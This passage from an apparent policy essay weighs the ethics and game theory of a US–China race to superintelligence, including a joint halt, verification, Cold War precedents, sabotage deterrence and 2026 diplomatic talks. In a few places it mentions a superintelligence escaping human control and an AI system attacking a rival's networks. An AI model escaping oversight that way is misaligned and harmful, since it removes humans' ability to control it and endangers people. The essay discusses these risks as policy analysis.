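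The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays from Perry World House and RAND, that speeding up AGI development could make relations between the powers more stable. Nuclear deterrence already restrains both countries to some extent. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They expect the danger of war to grow if it becomes obvious that the other side's AI is rapidly improving itself.

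Deterring an attack is different from deterring a race, though. American strength may have helped keep the Soviet Union from attacking, but it did not stop Stalin from building the hydrogen bomb. China's response to American chip controls looks more like a spiral than deterrence, since China put more effort into making its own chips after 2022. Even that evidence is mixed. China had set targets for domestic chip production as early as 2015, so the controls gave it a stronger reason to do something it already wanted to do.

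The two camps can agree on one kind of strength, which is resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) traces the danger of an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. It recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less to fear from coming second. In the example, resilience would lower the loss from 1.2 toward 0.7, and the spiral would stop early without either side having to trust the other.

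Leads in AI may also be shorter than the countries racing for them assume. Abiri cites a Stanford index showing that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model on a public chatbot ranking fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. If a rival can catch up within months, countries have less reason to fear coming second or to value coming first. But a chatbot ranking doesn't measure military power, and Abiri concedes that even a brief lead could justify the sacrifice if it gave a country a decisive advantage during that time. People who expect AI to speed up its own development think a lead of a few months could be enough.

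## If both sides are in danger, must they seek a joint halt before racing?

A government in a supreme emergency may do what morality normally forbids only as a last resort, when no acceptable alternative would avert the danger. In a mutual emergency this condition leads to an argument that applies to both sides:

1. Neither government may set aside a moral limit while it has an acceptable alternative.
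2. Each country is in danger because of the other's program.
3. If both programs stopped, both dangers would end.
4. So neither government may claim that it has no alternative until it has seriously tried to get both programs stopped.

Britain had no such alternative in 1940. Hitler was not conquering Europe out of fear of British bombers, so grounding them would not have made Britain safer. American and Chinese leaders could each remove the other's fear by stopping, if each could be sure the other had stopped too.

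A joint halt would be an agreement not to build superintelligence, so both countries could go on using AI in hospitals and factories. Either government could also keep building data centers and training models while it negotiated, as long as it kept to the limits it wanted permission to break. For example, it would still have to run the six-month safety test.

Last resort is more workable as a standard if it requires a government to exhaust only the reasonable alternatives before acting. A government that had to exhaust every alternative could never act, because it could always send one more envoy. Which alternatives are reasonable depends partly on how close the danger is.

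### Would a halt end both dangers?

A joint halt would protect each country from a rival with superintelligence. It would also remove the risk that a superintelligence escapes human control, which neither country can remove by winning the race.

A joint halt would not make either country completely safe. Engineers would remember what they had learned and the chips would still exist, so either government could start again. Another country might build superintelligence instead, unless the agreement also restricted everyone else's supply of advanced chips. Ordinary AI would continue to improve drones and cyberattacks, and China would stay behind in chips and models.

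These gaps weaken the claim that a halt would end both dangers, but the argument only requires that a halt bring the danger below the level of a supreme emergency. China already lives with the present American lead, and its survival is not in doubt. A halt would also deprive both countries of the medicines and wealth that superintelligence might bring. That loss is serious, but a government that refused a halt to gain those benefits could no longer claim to be acting to survive.

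### What counts as a serious attempt?

Walzer's criticism of Hiroshima suggests one standard for what counts as trying to negotiate. He thinks the Americans owed Japan a negotiation, and repeating their demand for unconditional surrender would not have been one. If they could achieve that aim only by killing vast numbers of people, he argues, they had to settle for less. By the same reasoning, a government that will accept nothing short of dominance in AI has not tried to negotiate, even if it holds many meetings.

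*Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass 2020) proposes a test for states that claim a supreme emergency to justify acquiring nuclear weapons. Such a state must first exhaust all reasonable military and diplomatic options, use the weapons only for self-defense, and work to get rid of them once the emergency ends. Pakistan would have to pursue peace with India over Kashmir before it could call its bomb a last resort, and Israel would have to pursue a settlement with the Palestinians.

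Bass admits such efforts may fail. The other side may refuse, extremists may wreck the talks, and Israel might face Iranian threats even after a settlement. He defends the test because it gives governments a reason to try. He also says seeking peace doesn't mean giving in to unjust demands.

To meet this standard, a government offering to halt AI development would have to be willing to accept the same terms in its rival's place, which is Hare's test of consistency applied to a treaty. The offer would also have to come from someone with the authority to keep it, require that government to give up something it values, and explain how each side could check on the other.

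The timing of talks is harder to settle, because a country that is behind has a reason to prolong them while it catches up, and a country that is ahead has a reason to end them early. Either could fairly set a deadline if the other had a real chance of meeting it.

### How a joint exit failed in 1945 and 1946

On September 11, 1945, five weeks after Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, who was about to retire as Secretary of War, sent President Truman a memorandum on the atomic bomb. He proposed that the United States, after consulting Britain, approach Moscow directly and offer to stop developing and making atomic weapons if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. The United States might also impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed that none would use one without the consent of the others.

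Stimson warned that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet distrust. He thought that whether the Soviets got the bomb in four years or twenty mattered less than whether they were willing partners when they did. He also thought the Soviets would not take the offer seriously if it came from a large group of nations.

Truman's cabinet discussed the idea on September 21. Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official at the State Department, supported a direct approach, and James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, opposed it. Truman took the problem to the new United Nations instead.

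Nine months after Stimson's memorandum, Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his representative, presented the American plan there. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and would send inspectors into every country. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

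Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months after the treaty took effect. Each government would punish violators under its own laws. Negotiators would work out international controls separately, and the veto would stay.

Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs, and Gromyko's would have destroyed the American bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. At the end of December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet agreement and never took effect.

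The American offer was generous in one respect, because the United States would eventually have given up its atomic monopoly. But Baruch refused to compromise on the veto, and the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. Stalin's crash program was already ten months old when Gromyko spoke. Neither government would have accepted its own plan if it had been in the other's position, so by that standard neither made a serious attempt.

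Stimson's proposal came closer, although it relied heavily on trust. Holloway's research suggests that Stalin would have wanted a bomb whatever Washington offered, so the proposal might well have failed. A Soviet refusal would still have been useful evidence, because when Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb in 1950, he could have pointed to a fair offer that Moscow had turned down.

The same quarrel over which step comes first could easily arise over AI. An immediate freeze would preserve the American lead, so China might want the United States to lift chip controls first. Americans would probably want inspectors in Chinese data centers before they gave up anything. Small matched steps might avoid the problem. For example, each country could open one large data center to the other's inspectors on the same day.

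### Does each side want to cheat?

The chance of agreement depends on what each government would do if it were sure the other would hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma of the safety test, each would still break its limits, because doing so makes it safer whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer to hold back if it were sure the other would too, and races only because it fears the other will. The trust dilemma is the same game as the stag hunt in the fear-spiral model.

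The countries have a duty to try for a halt whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, both do better under an agreement they can enforce than in a race. But that agreement needs penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, whereas in a trust dilemma each country mainly needs reassurance that the other will stop too.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They borrow their assumptions from people who want to race: that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that if these assumptions hold, racing is dangerous even for the winner.

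One danger of racing is that the losing country might attack pre-emptively. Another is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires rapid improvement, which would leave engineers little time to learn how to control each new system. The third is that whoever controlled the winning system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end American democracy.

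Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with these payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

Each country should race if it is sure the other will, since 1 is better than 0. If the other holds back, restraint is much better, at 10 instead of 2. Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Restraint is then worth 10q on average and racing is worth 1 + q, so on these figures a government should hold back whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11 percent.

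The result depends almost entirely on the value of 2 for racing alone. If it were 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that the other side would halt before halting itself. If it were 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, and no amount of confidence would be enough. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to think that a lone winner would be in danger, but they don't measure the danger. A president who trusted American engineers to control the system, and expected to finish before China could react, might put the value of racing alone well above 10.

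In another of their examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build it. An agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5 percent would make stopping the safer choice, even with some risk of cheating.

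### Can each side check on the other?

Inspectors who learn enough to confirm that a country is obeying a treaty may also learn its military secrets. Katzke and Futerman take this point from political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think it is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspection works best when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and is not used throughout the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, so Katzke and Futerman think a treaty covering all AI would be infeasible.

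They are more hopeful about superintelligence. Training the most capable models currently takes enormous data centers, which satellites can see. A country could keep its military computing in separate buildings, so that inspections would reveal less about it. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could each catch some of what the others missed.

This seems right about large construction projects but too optimistic about what happens inside them, which satellites can't show. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their case would weaken if developers could spread training across many sites or use better methods that need far fewer chips. A halt would still be easier to check than a promise to test carefully, because outsiders can rarely tell when a test has been skipped.

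### When is a moratorium in a country's own interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose to race or to pause. One country can be ahead, and winning can be worth a great deal. Pausing means taking every safety precaution, which slows a country down but leaves it in the contest. If a country that raced wins, the model assumes a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe for both, based on surveys of AI researchers.

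A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. A catastrophe is worth −C to both. The model also includes uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The greater the uncertainty, the less a lead or a burst of speed decides who wins. Depending on these quantities, the countries end up in one of four situations:

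| Situation | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |
| Preemption | Both race |

Under the formulas, two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest with low uncertainty are in Preemption if C is below about 1.6, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and in Safe Harmony above that. If uncertainty is twice as high, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a country gains less by racing.

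The result changes if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1.4, but the laggard still races against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values the countries are in Subversion, where the leader's restraint gives the laggard its best chance to overtake. So the United States could sincerely want a pause while it leads and still find China unwilling, and the reverse could happen if China took the lead.

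Because losing everything is worth 0, C measures how much worse a catastrophe is than total defeat. A government that thinks defeat would be as bad as human extinction sets C at 0. In an even, winner-takes-all contest, two governments with that view would race at both levels of uncertainty used above. They could hold back only if uncertainty were more than twice as high again. Bessent's remark that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won comes close to that view. A government has less reason to accept a safety pause the worse it thinks defeat by its rival would be.

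A true halt may be easier to accept than a pause, because under a pause one country still wins. Suppose C is 1 and the contest is again even, with low uncertainty. If both countries pause, each has an even chance of losing, so the result is worth 0.5 to each. Racing while the other country pauses is worth 0.57, so both race.

Now suppose the two countries agree that neither will build superintelligence. A country that broke the agreement alone would be sure to finish first but would run a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, so cheating would be worth 0.7. A government that mainly wanted to survive might value the halt at 0.9 and keep its word, but a government that wanted supremacy would value the halt less and might cheat.

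Roussel and colleagues think perceived C is rising, which would make a moratorium more likely. They cite warnings from researchers, American opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the network of safety institutes that governments began to build after a summit in Britain that year. This evidence is modest, since Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office and American polls are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker that chooses only once, although Roussel and colleagues note that a president facing an election may act against the country's long-term interest.

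### What if the rival refuses or cheats?

If China rejected an American offer, its refusal would strengthen the American claim to have no alternative, but not by much if the terms were unfair. Even after a fair offer, the United States would have to consider other options, such as tightening chip controls with its allies, protecting its nuclear forces and networks, or competing without skipping safety tests. A Chinese refusal also would not reduce the rights of people in Brazil or Nigeria, whom an American gamble would endanger too.

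Cheating is the harder case. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but had no provision for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Ken Alibek, one of the program's leaders, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991. His account fits a trust dilemma, since he thought he was responding to a rival's program. It also suggests that inspections twenty years earlier might have eased that suspicion.

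The Soviet case also counts against Katzke and Futerman's view that a treaty on superintelligence would need little enforcement because rational governments would see that cheating wasn't in their interest. Soviet officials may have acted rationally on their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong.

Ukraine is another warning. It gave up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and in 1994 Russia promised to respect its borders. As Bass recounts, Russia broke that promise in 2014 by invading and annexing Crimea, and Ukraine had little other protection. The United States still had a nuclear deterrent when the Soviet Union broke the germ weapons treaty, so it was much safer.

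A country that agreed to halt AI development would want similar insurance. It could keep its engineers employed on other AI work and store chips under joint seal, so it could resume quickly if its rival broke the agreement. These measures would make cheating less rewarding, but would also make the halt easier to abandon.

How much cheating matters depends on how long it goes undetected and how fast AI improves. If inspectors would discover a secret project within two months, the cheater would gain about two months. Someone who thinks AI will improve gradually can accept that risk, but someone who expects it to improve itself within weeks would need almost continuous monitoring before accepting a halt.

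A government that found a violation could respond in proportion. An undeclared data center might justify demanding access or suspending part of the agreement, but it would not justify abandoning every safety limit. Suspicion alone would justify even less.

### Living with an emergency that neither side can end

In chapter 17 of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each protected itself by threatening to destroy the other's cities with nuclear weapons. Mutual disarmament would clearly be better, he writes, but it would require both to cooperate, while either could adopt deterrence alone. Supreme emergency had therefore "become a permanent condition" for both sides.

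Walzer thinks the threat itself is immoral, because a government that makes it intends to commit mass murder under certain circumstances. The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to preventing road deaths by tying a baby to the front bumper of every car. Walzer replies that the babies would suffer from the first day, whereas the people threatened by nuclear deterrence lead normal lives and mostly forget about it. He accepts deterrence for the time being because it has prevented both conquest and nuclear war without bloodshed.

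Walzer accepts only the threat of nuclear attack. Carrying it out would be an act of pure destruction, and he holds that nuclear war will always be morally unacceptable. He also says governments must take opportunities to escape from deterrence, even when doing so is risky. Two governments that accept his view may both make the threat, but both must look for a way to stop making it.

Racing to superintelligence is harder to defend on these grounds. A government can threaten retaliation for forty years without killing anyone, but racing necessarily exposes people to its risks. Deterrence is dangerous too. Bass recalls that President Kennedy later put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. But deterrence becomes deadly when it fails, whereas even a successful race produces a machine more dangerous than any built along the way.

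The American Catholic bishops set stricter terms in *The Challenge of Peace*, a pastoral letter of 1983. They gave deterrence "a strictly conditioned moral acceptance" (quoted in Bass). A country could keep enough nuclear weapons to deter an attack but could not seek superiority or plan to fight a prolonged nuclear war. It had to judge each proposed weapon by whether that weapon made disarmament more or less likely. The bishops also called for verifiable agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new nuclear weapons.

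Applied to AI, the bishops' terms would let a country keep up with its rival to protect itself, but would rule out the "global AI dominance" that Washington has announced as its goal. Before starting a secret crash program, a government would also have to ask whether the secrecy would make a joint halt harder to verify, which it almost certainly would.

Bass thinks history has weakened the case for conditional acceptance. In the 1980s, many people accepted the American and Soviet arsenals as a temporary evil. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but the United States still has its arsenal. Bass concludes that almost none of today's nuclear standoffs meets the standard of supreme emergency. He notes that Walzer didn't consider even Napoleon a threat of that kind, and Bass doesn't think Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin is more menacing.

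Bass was writing about nuclear rivalry in 2020, and a Chinese superintelligence could pose a far greater threat than China does now. But he also warns that states invoke emergencies too early. Because a bomb takes years to build, a government will want to start before the danger arrives, just in case. A government that fears a rival's superintelligence faces the same temptation. If it starts early and keeps the program afterward, it will have claimed the exception both before and after the emergency.

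### Is threatening sabotage better than racing?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang forecast that great powers would attack one another's data centers, and explain how that prospect could deter a race. If one country makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. Because each country knows the others can do this, none has much to gain from trying. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

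If it works, a government whose offer of a halt had failed would still have something to try before abandoning its own safety limits, so abandoning them would not yet be a last resort. It could tell its rival which projects it would not tolerate and threaten to disable them. Like a nuclear threat, this one might never have to be carried out, but it would be much less wicked because the target is a building full of computers. Hendrycks and his coauthors recommend putting large data centers in remote places, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

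But countries would find it harder to avoid carrying out this threat than a nuclear one. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear line, because everyone can tell when a country has launched a nuclear attack. Nobody can say exactly when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, and a country that waits for certainty may wait too long. So it would have to attack based on intelligence about what a laboratory was about to do. Each side would be tempted to commit small acts of sabotage, which are easier to deny, and to hide its own work from the other's spies.

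The threat also works only if both countries remain vulnerable, which is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses in 1972. A country would weaken the arrangement if it buried its data centers, scattered them among hospitals, or kept its most capable models on a secure military network. Katzke and Futerman's warning about pre-emptive attack still applies, since a strike on American data centers could start a nuclear war.

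Threatening sabotage is therefore only partly comparable as a third option. It is morally better than racing as long as nobody has to act on the threat. Actual attacks would need their own justification, and a bombing raid that risked nuclear war would be at least as hard to defend as a skipped test. The threat looks most useful for enforcing an agreement. If both countries had agreed to a halt and inspectors had found a violation, the trigger for an attack would be much clearer than it is now.

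### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Under Trump, AI has come up mainly in trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication under* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue within those talks shortly before Xi visited Washington in September 2026.

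Trump and Xi agreed at that meeting to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed on a memorandum about crisis communication between their militaries. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the working groups could keep problems from escalating. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits.

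CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reports that the White House also said the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence". The term is less significant than it sounds because it replaces "artificial intelligence" as a name for the whole technology. A dialogue on super intelligence could therefore be about chatbots.

An incident channel could still help. If an American system escaped control and attacked Chinese networks, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that the attack was an accident. Bessent has said either country should be able to send such warnings about its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

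Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterward they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but "involved" could mean anything from making a decision to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

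At the Shenzhen summit, the two leaders still disagreed about AI rules. Trump opposed global regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before the meeting, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expected the new curbs to test the two countries' improved relations.

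Xi gives up little by calling for coordination, since China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. But Beijing may have its own reasons to mean it. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism*, notes that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, argued in September that AI threatens the party's rule and called for more control over the technology. If the party fears losing power to its own AI, it has something to gain from a halt even if it doesn't trust any American promise.

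Neither government has made a serious attempt at a joint halt. The channel and the military principle would make accidents less likely to turn into wars, but they don't limit how capable a system either country may build. Neither government has publicly offered to stop building superintelligence if the other does, or announced inspections to check that the other has stopped. They may be discussing more in private, but on the public record neither could yet say that it had no alternative to racing.

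The United States could test China's intentions without a treaty by announcing a pause of a few months, inviting China to join, and watching what Chinese laboratories did. Hyams, a former technology executive who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, argues that China would probably slow down if America did. He cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and notes that they have relied heavily on copying American models. If he is wrong, the United States would lose part of its lead but would have much better evidence for its claim.
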